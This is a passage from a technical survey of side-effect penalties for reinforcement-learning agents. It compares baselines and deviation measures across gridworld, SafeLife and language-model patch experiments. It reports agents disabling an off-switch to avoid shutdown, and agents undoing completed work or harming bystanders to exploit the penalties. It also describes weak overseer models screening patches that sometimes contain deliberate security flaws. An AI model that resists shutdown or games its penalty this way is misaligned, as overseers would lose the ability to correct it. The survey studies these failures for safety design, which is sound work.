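The proof fails in stochastic worlds, where the same action can have different results. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent standing still in a room. A human walks in and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the human knocks it over, and it should not break the vase itself if the human doesn't.

Suppose that the only future task needs an intact vase, and ignore discounting. The reference agent lives in a separate simulation, where its vase survives with probability 0.9. If the real agent does nothing, both vases survive with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If it keeps the human out, its own vase is certain to survive, and the probability that both survive rises to 0.9. This gives the agent a reason to interfere, which the baseline was supposed to prevent.

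Averaging over the possible baselines doesn't help. The vase is then 90% available in the baseline, so the truncated loss is 0.9 whenever the human breaks it, and the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.09. The agent reduces this to zero by keeping the human out.

The appendix proposes comparing the outcome of the agent's actions with what would have happened without them on this particular occasion. In a simulation, the designer can rerun the world with the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance events. If the human was going to break the vase, it breaks in the rerun too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But the real world has no seed to reuse, and Krakovna told AXRP that she didn't find this solution very satisfying.

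Comparing average outcomes with and without a treatment can miss harm to individual patients. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so they look equally good compared with the average outcome without treatment. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, while the first harms none.

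Their measure of harm resembles a truncated penalty with an inaction baseline. It counts how much better off the patient would have been under a default action, given what actually happened, and ignores cases where the patient would have been worse off. It uses the patient's preferences, whereas side-effect penalties use reachability.

Calculating it requires a structural causal model, which gives the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a hidden random factor. The model is used to work out what would have happened if the action had been different and the hidden factor the same. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) emphasises that transition probabilities alone cannot determine this, because many causal models can produce the same probabilities.

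Suppose the agent walks across the room and the human breaks the vase. The human had a 10% chance of breaking it whether the agent moved or stood still. The human may have taken no notice of the agent, in which case the vase would have broken anyway. Or the human may have broken it while stepping around the moving agent, and would have broken it on other occasions while stepping around a stationary one. In that case, the vase would have survived this time if the agent had done nothing. Both explanations fit the same probabilities.

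Lally and colleagues calculate the range of answers across all the causal models that fit. In one example with three states, two counterfactual outcomes could each have any probability from 0 to 1. They narrow such ranges with two assumptions. One, counterfactual stability, allows the outcome to change only if the different action makes some other outcome relatively more likely. In the vase example, the probabilities are the same for both actions, so under this assumption the vase would have broken anyway and the agent is not at fault.

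This seems a reasonable assumption, but it gives a clear answer only because we know the two probabilities are equal. An agent would have to estimate them from data. If the true figures were 12% when it moves and 8% when it stands still, the vase might have survived. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the method to probabilities known only to lie within an interval, and calculates limits that hold for every set of probabilities and every causal model not ruled out.

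Neither paper deals with side-effect penalties, and a designer who applied these results to such a penalty would still have to choose a point within the range. If the designer assumes that the vase would have survived, the agent has a reason to keep the human out. If the designer assumes that the vase would have broken, the agent may escape a penalty for damage it helped to cause.

Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a world very different from the one in which the agent did nothing. An ordinary movement can eventually change the weather. Almost every action therefore gets a large penalty, so there may be no weight $\lambda$ that allows ordinary work and still deters real damage.

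### Undoing a finished task

Even in a deterministic world, the inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. Suppose the agent's task is to rescue the vase, and it earns its reward when it takes the vase off the belt. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen, so the baseline is X (broken) while the actual state is T (on the table). Whether the agent has a reason to return to the baseline depends on the deviation measure.

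- An undiscounted absolute penalty is $2/3$ at every step until the vase is broken again, because the rescue made two states available that would otherwise have been lost.
- An undiscounted truncated penalty is zero. The agent can reach every state from T, so it has lost nothing.
- A discounted truncated penalty with $\gamma = 0.99$ is $(1-\gamma^2)/3 \approx 0.0066$ per step. The broken state is two steps away from T but is already present in the baseline, so the rescue has made it slightly harder to reach.

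With 18 steps left and $\lambda = 1$, the absolute penalty totals 12 if the agent leaves the vase on the table. If the agent puts it back on the belt, the penalty is $2/3$ for the one step before the vase falls, and zero afterwards. The discounted truncated penalty totals about 0.12 and 0.003 in the same two cases. These amounts are tiny, but the agent has already collected its reward and has no other incentive to keep the vase intact. The designer cannot solve the problem by reducing $\lambda$, since that shrinks both penalties in proportion.

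Krakovna and colleagues observed this behavior, called offsetting, in a 2019 gridworld where rescuing a vase earned a reward of 50, episodes lasted 20 steps and moving did not reduce the reward. An agent without any penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that it rescued the vase and left it alone. With a discounted relative reachability penalty measured from the inaction baseline, the score was 0, so the penalty caused the damage it was intended to prevent.

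The same paper also tested the inaction baseline in the other worlds, including one where the agent could disable its off-switch. In the table, "yes" means the agent behaved as intended.

| Deviation measure with the inaction baseline | Leaves the sushi | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner | Leaves the off-switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Yes | No | No | Yes |
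| Unreachability, undiscounted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, truncated | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, truncated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, truncated | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
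| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No measure passed all four tests. With relative reachability and attainable utility, an absolute penalty helps in the off-switch test because it discourages the agent from gaining options by avoiding shutdown. In the vase test, the same penalty gives the agent a reason to reverse the gain from the rescue. According to the paper, the "sometimes" result for attainable utility was probably due to the learning process failing to converge.

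In the first version of the gridworld, Krakovna told AXRP, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt to earn the reward for rescuing it again. She stopped this by making it impossible for the agent to catch up with a vase it had put back, so that flaw in the reward does not explain the vase example.

But Lindner and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is common. Designers usually reward completing a task, but they often want it done for its consequences, and nobody can assign a reward to all of those. The interviewer on AXRP gave the example of an AI that cures cancer. The people it saves go on to do many things that would not have happened otherwise, and each one departs from the inaction baseline. Naiff and Goel add that undoing something becomes more dangerous over time, because other people will have made decisions that depend on it.

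An agent should sometimes undo its own effects, as when it closes a door it had to open. Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggested in 2020 that designers keep the inaction baseline and change the task reward, so that the agent gets a reward in every state where the task remains done. If the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step while the vase is intact, it no longer gains by breaking the vase under the undiscounted absolute penalty as long as $2\lambda/3 < 1$, or $\lambda < 1.5$.

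Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects of the finished task. Many tasks also have no clear finished state. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. This last objection seems particularly serious because preventing that resistance was the main argument for using an absolute penalty.

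As an alternative for tasks with occasional rewards, Krakovna, posting as Vika, suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the baseline would begin with the vase on the table, where it stays if the agent does nothing, so the penalty would be zero. But if the agent earns some reward at every step, the baseline restarts at every step, and the comparison covers only the agent's latest action.

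## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step

A baseline that restarts at every step is the stepwise baseline. The agent goes back to the state it was in just before its latest action and works out where a single no-op would have led instead:

$$s'_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid s_{t-1}, \varnothing)$$

Turner and colleagues introduced this baseline in 2019 to stop agents from offsetting. It is the state that would follow from the previous one if the agent did nothing for one step, and that one-step difference is enough to remove the agent's reason to interfere. On the step when the customer eats the sushi, the previous state still contains the sushi, but in the stepwise baseline, as in the actual state, the customer has eaten it.

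Turner and colleagues link each baseline to a different assumption about what makes the world suitable for people's real goals. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that the world is already suitable when the agent arrives; for the inaction baseline, that processes already under way will make it suitable; and for the stepwise baseline, that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. Suppose the agent saves a vase from breaking and somebody then puts flowers in it. The vase is still broken in the inaction baseline, but the stepwise baseline includes the flowers, so under it an agent that knocks the vase over is penalized for spoiling them too.

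### Paying once for each effect

The attainable utility penalty already contains this comparison. With its scaling term, the agent's full reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator is the total the agent could still achieve on its auxiliary goals if it did nothing now. This scaling works only if the auxiliary rewards are positive. A designer can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action.

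The scaling makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret, since an action that leaves the agent unable to achieve anything on any auxiliary goal receives a penalty of exactly $\lambda$. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal had this effect because it ended the episode. It also earned a reward of 1, so the net reward was $1 - \lambda$, and agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never reached the goal.

If the agent does nothing, $a = \varnothing$ and every term in the numerator is the difference between a number and itself. Doing nothing therefore always costs zero, whatever is happening in the world and whatever the agent did earlier. (This is reassuring only where doing nothing is harmless, which it isn't for an agent driving along a winding road.)

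The agent is also penalized only once for each effect. After it moves a vase, the next comparison starts with the vase already moved, so the vase is in its new position in both the actual state and the baseline. The penalty depends only on the current state and action, so the agent does not have to count the steps since the start, as it must with the inaction baseline.

Actions other than the no-op usually cost something, even a step across an empty room. The bound on lost value in *Avoiding side effects in complex environments* also limits the cost of actions the agent can easily reverse. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most $k$ steps, the value of an auxiliary goal can differ between them by at most

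$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.97$, a move that the agent can reverse in one step changes the value by 1, and a permanent change can alter it by up to about 33. With $\gamma = 0.5$, these figures would be 1 and 2, so moving around would be penalized at least half as much as breaking something. This fits Turner and colleagues' 2019 finding that agents with a low $\gamma$ received a substantial penalty for moving.

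### The rescued vase

In the belt example, the vase starts on the belt (B), and it falls and breaks (X) unless the agent moves it to the table (T). The table below uses the undiscounted absolute version of relative reachability. The last column includes a correction to the penalty, which the next few paragraphs explain.

| Action | State after the action | State after doing nothing instead | Penalty, next states only | Penalty, with forecasts |
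|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue the vase from B | T | X | $2/3$ | $2/3$ |
| Wait, with the vase at T | T | T | 0 | 0 |
| Put the vase back from T | B | T | 0 | $2\gamma/3$ |
| Wait, with the vase at B | X | X | 0 | 0 |

The rescue adds a penalty of $2/3$ and waiting afterwards adds nothing, so the total remains $2/3$ however long the episode lasts. With the inaction baseline, the same penalty added up to 12 over the 18 remaining steps, and the agent could avoid most of it by breaking the vase, which it now has no reason to do.

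But the agent also has no reason not to put the vase back on the belt. If it compares only the next states, putting the vase back incurs no penalty, because all three states are reachable from the belt as well as from the table. Doing nothing while the vase falls incurs no penalty either. An agent that wanted the table clear could therefore put the vase on the belt and wait for it to break without being penalized.

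The mistake comes from the definition of reachability, which assumes that the agent will follow the best available policy. A vase on the belt counts as safe because the agent could still rescue it. One step later, the agent fails to rescue it and incurs no penalty, because it doesn't rescue the vase in the baseline either. Comparing next states detects effects that can no longer be prevented, even if they haven't happened yet, but misses effects that the agent could still prevent and won't.

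Turner and colleagues give an example of the same problem that involves an off-switch. The agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which it is running. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, the value of this goal is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it does nothing at the first step, the value is still $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because $Q$ is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal from the next step on, which includes disabling the switch then. The difference is 1. Compared with an actual shutdown, it would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 when $\gamma = 0.996$. With the scaling term and $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty for disabling the switch is less than 0.003, which hardly deters the agent if its main goal is worth 1.

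### Inaction rollouts

The remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. The agent compares the forecast from its actual state with the forecast from the baseline.

Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later step. This is simple, but it misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues included every later step in 2019. If $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops from $s$, and $V_x$ measures what the agent can achieve on goal $x$, the rollout value is

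$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V_x\big(s^{(k)}\big)$$

The weights add up to 1, so this is an average of what the agent could achieve at each point in the forecast, with earlier points weighted more heavily. The penalty uses the differences between rollout values instead of those between $V_x(s'_t)$ and $V_x(s_t)$.

Now suppose the agent puts the vase back. From the table, the forecast is T at every step. All three states stay reachable, and each has a rollout value of 1. From the belt, the forecast is B now and X for ever after. X is reachable throughout, but B and T are reachable only at the first point, so each has a rollout value of $1-\gamma$. The agent has lost $\gamma$ on two of the three states:

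$$\frac{\gamma + \gamma + 0}{3} = \frac{2\gamma}{3}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this penalty is 0.66. The agent receives it when it puts the vase on the belt, one step before the vase breaks. Here $\gamma$ weights the points in the forecast, while reachability itself is undiscounted. A truncated penalty is also 0.66 because the change is a loss. Later effects count for less, but with this $\gamma$ a loss a hundred steps away still has more than a third of its full weight.

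In a deterministic world the agent can work out rollout values recursively. If $I(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ after one no-op, then

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)V_x(s) + \gamma\,RV_x(I(s))$$

The agent still needs a model to predict what will happen if it does nothing. Doing nothing also still carries no penalty, so rollouts give the agent no reason to undo a delayed side effect it has already set in motion.

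### Two gridworld comparisons from 2019

Krakovna and colleagues combined each of the three baselines with the same eight versions of unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because the learning process had trouble converging. With the stepwise baseline, they used inaction rollouts for every measure.

The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. The agents used a perfect model to predict the outcome of a no-op. The table gives the number of deviation measures, out of eight, with which the agent behaved as intended.

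| World | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: leave the plate on the belt | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Vase: rescue it and leave it safe | 8 | 2, and a third some of the time | 8 |
| Box: keep it out of the corner | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Off-switch: leave it alone | 8 | 5 | Not tested |

Only the stepwise baseline avoided both interference and offsetting with every measure. In the box world, only the two versions of unreachability failed, and they failed with every baseline. These failures therefore came from the deviation measure, since both versions are insensitive to the size of an irreversible change.

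Krakovna and colleagues concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility did best with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability also did well with the inaction baseline, but that version of the penalty counts only permanent losses. They therefore recommended the stepwise baseline for any penalty meant to discourage reversible changes as well.

There were no stepwise results for the off-switch, because the method for computing rollouts assumed a deterministic world and that assumption failed there. All three failures with the inaction baseline involved truncated penalties.

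The experiment's setup favored every penalty. For each one, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of true performance the agent could not see. The table therefore shows that a good weight exists, but a designer without access to true performance might not find it. The vase world was also an easy test for rollouts, since the agent earned nothing by putting the vase back.

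Turner and colleagues had already tested the stepwise baseline with an off-switch. They started from an agent with an absolute attainable utility penalty, the stepwise baseline and rollouts, and changed one design choice at a time. Each of their five gridworlds tempted the agent into one kind of bad behaviour:

- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person who was pacing back and forth
- disabling an off-switch
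- rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

The agents first learned the values of 30 auxiliary goals over 6,000 episodes. Each goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Most agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and used rollouts of the same length. The "no rollouts" agent had no model and compared learned values for the next step only. In the table, "yes" means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

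| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, absolute penalty, rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, but no rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same, but starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same, but inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same, but counting only decreases | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
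| Relative reachability, truncated, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Every change to the first agent caused at least one failure. The inaction baseline led to offsetting, and the starting-state baseline led the agent to interfere with the pallet.

The agent without rollouts disabled the switch because it lost almost nothing by doing so, as in the calculation above. Turner and colleagues give the same explanation for the starting-state agent, but the starting-state baseline also creates an incentive to avoid shutdown, which probably contributed. Both agents left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, at which point they gained nothing by reaching the goal.

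These results separate the effects of the baseline and the deviation measure better than any other experiment of the period. They don't show that attainable utility is a better measure than relative reachability, because the relative reachability agent also had a different baseline and a truncated penalty. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, argues that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and an absolute penalty. The experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this for the box, vase and sushi environments, which closely resemble three of the five tests.

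### A larger and less predictable world

Gridworlds like these have a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder set of tests and noted that penalties such as attainable utility needed further research before use in large, changing environments. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves among the cells and can create or destroy them. The environments have billions of states, and a small disturbance can spread far.

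In *Avoiding side effects in complex environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried the stepwise baseline there. They kept the comparison with a single no-op, dropped the rollouts and the scaling term, and used only one auxiliary goal. They let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximize this reward and another 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty.

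The tasks rewarded the agent for building or removing certain patterns. Green cells did not affect the reward, and the researchers used them to measure side effects. They compared where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. So the researchers trained the agent with a stepwise baseline but evaluated it against something very close to an inaction baseline.

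The table compares this agent to an ordinary learner with no penalty and to a learner penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | Side effects with the stepwise penalty, as a share of the ordinary learner's | Reward with the stepwise penalty | Agent with the starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than the ordinary learner's | Few side effects, but less reward than the stepwise agent |
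| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects than the stepwise agent, but less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than the stepwise agent, but less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

In the first three tasks, little changes unless the agent acts, so a penalty for departing from the starting state is almost the same as the researchers' hidden score. Unsurprisingly, it prevented side effects well in those tasks. In the last task, new cells keep appearing, and the agent with the starting-state penalty wandered without getting anything done. The stepwise agent had its clearest success on this task, as we would expect from the theory.

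The missing rollouts did less harm than in the off-switch world. This is probably because an agent can rarely restore a green pattern after disturbing it, so the learned values already reflect most of the damage. The paper does not test this explanation.

Other results were harder to explain. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, the opposite of the pattern in the small gridworlds. A purely random auxiliary goal, made without the trained network, cut side effects by 48% on the task with random new cells but only slightly on the others. This weakens the idea that almost any set of goals will work. A final weight of $\lambda = 0.5$ made the agent more cautious, and with larger weights it stopped moving. The paper also notes that some environments lack a no-op action to compare with.

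### Choosing a reference action for language models

Software agents built on language models usually have no obvious no-op, and nobody can compute the best achievable value of an auxiliary goal for them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the stepwise penalty and replace both parts. The designer names a reference action $a_0(s)$ for each state, and a group of overseers, which may be smaller language models, score the possible actions. If $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$, the penalty is

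$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i} \big| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0(s)) \big|$$

The agent picks the action that maximizes its own score minus $\lambda_t \Delta(s,a)$. The penalty for the reference action $a_0$ is always zero, as it was for the no-op. But $a_0$ is meant to be safe, whereas the no-op only represented what would happen by default. The penalty also no longer measures lost options, unless the overseers' scores measure what the agent could still achieve.

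The weight changes during use. After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to step $t$ is at most

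$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent choose the reference action everywhere. The proof assumes that the reference action never causes any loss and that the overseers' scores distinguish it from every other action.

They tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each one, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate security flaw. The reference action was to submit the least-effort patch. Ten overseers, all using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch after seeing only a few of the project's files.

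| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches submitted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the reference action | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept flaws close to the target but lost much of the benefit of the stronger patches. At a target of 5%, the agent solved only slightly more issues than it would have by always submitting the low-effort patch. This happened because the method measures every option against a weak one, and a much better patch may also look very different to the overseers.

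In a second test, agents played text adventure games that contain ethical choices. The games have no "do nothing" action, so the reference action in each state was the one with the fewest ethical violations. In one game, a target of 10% reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, the same target reduced violations from 30% to 8.2%, but the agent lost about a quarter of its reward.

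Overman and Bayati also compared their adjustable-weight method with a fixed-weight attainable utility penalty in a gridworld where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. Staying put was the reference action for both. In a 70-step winter trial, the fixed-weight agent once waited for 33 steps, while the adjustable-weight agent never waited for more than 12. In longer runs with nearly equal rates of harm, the adjustable-weight agent earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed-weight agent. However, the paper counts all animals in the agent's cell as harmed, even if the agent hasn't moved. Staying put was therefore not harmless, and the proof does not strictly apply to this experiment.

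Finally, they checked how much the choice of reference action mattered in the software test. With a target of 10% flawed patches, they tried the low-effort patch, the patch with the lowest penalty, the patch whose worst score from any overseer was highest, and the patch with the highest average score. The rate of flawed patches stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%, and they conclude that the method does not need a perfectly chosen reference action. But the method adjusts its weight to keep this rate near the target, so the result is weak evidence about the other harms of a bad choice. Those harms would reduce the number of issues solved, which they do not report for this comparison.

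## Delayed effects and the duty to undo them

With inaction rollouts, an agent is penalized for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion. Its later actions can't change that penalty, so the penalty gives it no reason to stop the harm.

Krakovna, posting as Vika in 2020, traced this problem to a conflict between two aims. Designers want to penalize the agent for delayed harm, but they also want to remove its incentive for offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes every such incentive, even though an agent should sometimes undo what it has done. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts this baseline because the agent is penalized only once for each action and never for inaction, but those two properties also cause the problem.

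### The open door

Krakovna and colleagues illustrated a delayed effect in 2020 with an agent that has to go to the store. The agent must open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it, which takes one extra step.

To see when the penalty applies, suppose the only option that counts is using the vase, which is worth 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it has broken. The wind breaks the vase one step after the door opens. With rollout values, the penalties before multiplying by $\lambda$ are as follows.

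| Action | Forecast after the action | Forecast after doing nothing instead | Truncated penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door and step outside | Vase intact now, broken from the next step | Vase intact | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |
| Then walk on, leaving the door open | Vase broken | Vase broken | 0 | 0 |
| Or close the door | Vase intact | Vase broken | 0 | 1 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent incurs a penalty of $0.99\lambda$ for opening the door, whatever it does next. Once it is outside, the door was already open in the previous state, so the vase breaks in the baseline as well, and walking on adds no penalty. The agent therefore walks on rather than closing the door, which would delay it by a step and, under an absolute penalty, add a further $\lambda$ for saving an option that would otherwise have disappeared.

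In the inaction baseline, the agent never left the house, so the door is shut and the vase is intact. The agent is penalised $\lambda$ on every step after the vase breaks and can avoid this penalty by closing the door. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 running the default policy from the start of the episode, although they had favoured the stepwise baseline a year earlier.

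If the stepwise penalty counted gains as negative penalties, closing the door would give the agent a reward of $\lambda$. Discounted by one step, this exactly cancels the $\gamma\lambda$ penalty for opening the door. But the same rule would reward the agent for taking a customer's sushi off the belt, since that also saves an option that was about to disappear. The reward is safe only when the agent created the danger itself, and the previous state doesn't record whether the agent just opened the door or the owner left it open.

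### The red light

In Vika's other example, an agent drives a car on a straight road from A to B. The agent must accelerate to set off. After that, the car keeps its speed unless the agent acts, so the no-op now means driving on. Further along, the car faces a red light and a pedestrian is crossing the road.

Let $R$ be the reward for reaching B, $H$ the total penalty for hitting the pedestrian before multiplying by $\lambda$, and $c$ the small loss from stopping. If we ignore the other effects of driving and use a truncated penalty, the three plans have the following values.

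| Plan | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| Drive through the red light | $R - \lambda H$ | $R - \lambda H$ |
| Stop at the light, then drive on | $R - \lambda H - c$ | $R - c$ |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs a penalty of $\lambda H$ when it accelerates, because the car would hit the pedestrian if nobody controlled it from then on. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later brakes, so stopping is worth $c$ less than driving through for any $\lambda$. The agent therefore runs the pedestrian over if $\lambda$ is small and never leaves A if $\lambda$ is large. With the inaction baseline, the agent stops at the light whenever $\lambda H > c$ and $R > c$.

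Part of the problem comes from the forecast. Lindner and colleagues object to rollouts in which the agent does nothing after its current action, because an agent that jumps would have no chance to plan its landing. They suggest forecasting with another policy, such as the one the agent is following. A driver who intended to brake would then incur no penalty for accelerating. Once the car is moving, however, doing nothing still leads to a collision, so the driver could also abandon the plan to brake without penalty.

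In a comment to Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong argued instead that the penalty needs more information about what things mean, since a pedestrian's death is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, including the pigeon's flight, and that the deviation measure should determine how much each effect matters. This seems right for the red light case, because an agent with a stepwise baseline is penalized for the pedestrian's death too early, however heavily the measure weighs it.

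### Means and ends

Whether an agent should undo an effect depends on why it caused the effect. If its task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, the unbroken vase is the goal, so we want the agent to leave it intact. If it opens a door to go shopping, the open door is only a means and lets in an unwanted draught, so we want the agent to close it.

No baseline of the usual kind can make this distinction. Lindner and colleagues write the baseline as $b(s_0, s_{t-1}, t)$, a function of the starting state, the previous state and the time, but not the task. Suppose one agent opens the front door to go shopping, and another opens the same door because somebody asked it to air the room. The physical states and the baseline are identical in both cases, but the first agent should close the door, while the second would undo its work by closing it. Under the inaction baseline, both agents have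 a reason to close the door, and under the stepwise baseline, neither does. The obvious source for the missing information is the task reward.

### Leaving the distinction to the reward

Krakovna's 2020 proposal keeps the inaction baseline and rewards every state in which the task remains done, because designers can reasonably be expected to describe what an agent should achieve but cannot list everything it should leave alone. In the shopping example, the reward covers getting to the store but not closing the door, so the agent still has a reason to close it.

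The weight $\lambda$ must now be low enough that the agent doesn't undo its own work and high enough that it closes the door. If the reward is 1 per step and the departure from the baseline is $2/3$, as for the rescued vase, $\lambda$ must be below 1.5. Suppose also that closing the door delays completion by one step, which loses a reward of 1, and that a broken vase would add a penalty of $\lambda$ on each of 18 later steps. The agent closes the door if $18\lambda > 1$, so $\lambda$ must be above about 0.06. Any weight between these limits produces the right behaviour.

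Vika's alternative of restarting the inaction baseline whenever a reward arrives works only if rewards are rare. Many designers add small rewards for progress, and each would restart the comparison. The new baseline also has to keep changing as the environment would if the agent did nothing. A baseline fixed in the rewarded state would be a starting-state baseline and would bring back interference.

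Restarting the baseline can also leave delayed effects unpenalized. If the agent reaches the store before the wind has knocked over the vase, the new baseline starts with the door open, so the vase breaks there too and the agent avoids a penalty. Vika therefore adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, which penalize the agent for harm already on its way. The agent can avoid this penalty by closing the door before it receives the reward, but the method works less well when the cleanup has to come after the reward. A cooking robot rewarded for serving dinner would be penalized for the forecast kitchen fire when it served the food, and would then have no reason to go back and turn off the stove.

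### How well the proposal holds up

Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to rewarding a finished task at every step, and some are more serious than others. The danger that the agent will ignore side effects seems limited. With $\lambda = 1$ in the example above, the reward exceeds the penalty by $1/3$ per step, so the agent would accept further damage that adds up to $1/3$ per step to the penalty. But it would do so only when the harm is inseparable from the finished task. If the agent can finish the task without the harm, or repair it later, it keeps the whole reward and incurs a smaller penalty.

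The consequences of a finished task are harder to deal with, because the designer cannot reward them all. A reward for keeping the vase intact does not protect the flowers that somebody later puts in it. The inaction baseline has no flowers in it, so under an absolute penalty the agent may still have a reason to remove them.

The objection that many tasks have no finished state also seems strong. In a chemical plant, for example, the reward comes from continuous production, so no state counts as finished. Rewards also arrive too often for a restarting baseline to work, so both versions of the proposal fail on the same tasks.

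Finally, an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished its task would lose future reward if it were shut down. Suppose that disabling the off-switch adds $1/3$ to the deviation on every later step, and that shutdown ends both rewards and penalties. An agent that disables the switch then earns $1 - \lambda$ per step, so it accepts shutdown only if $\lambda$ is at least 1. This shrinks the range of good weights from 0.06–1.5 to 1–1.5. A smaller penalty for disabling the switch would narrow the range further. An agent that had received a single reward for the task would have no further reward to protect.

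Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved. For tasks with a definite goal state, they propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The consequences of the task are the events that follow from the goal in this graph. A suitable baseline would stop the agent from interfering with these and let it undo anything else. In the shopping example, the open door lets the agent reach the store and, separately, causes the vase to break. The agent may prevent the breakage because it does not follow from being at the store.

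This makes the right distinction, but it needs a causal graph that somebody must supply or the agent must learn. It also protects every consequence of the goal, including harmful ones that we would want the agent to repair.

### A window of limited length

Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise between the stepwise and inaction baselines. The agent chooses a policy for the next $\tau$ steps, rather than a single action, and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. When the period ends, it starts a new comparison from the current state. Setting $\tau$ to one gives the stepwise baseline, and setting it to the length of the episode gives the inaction baseline.

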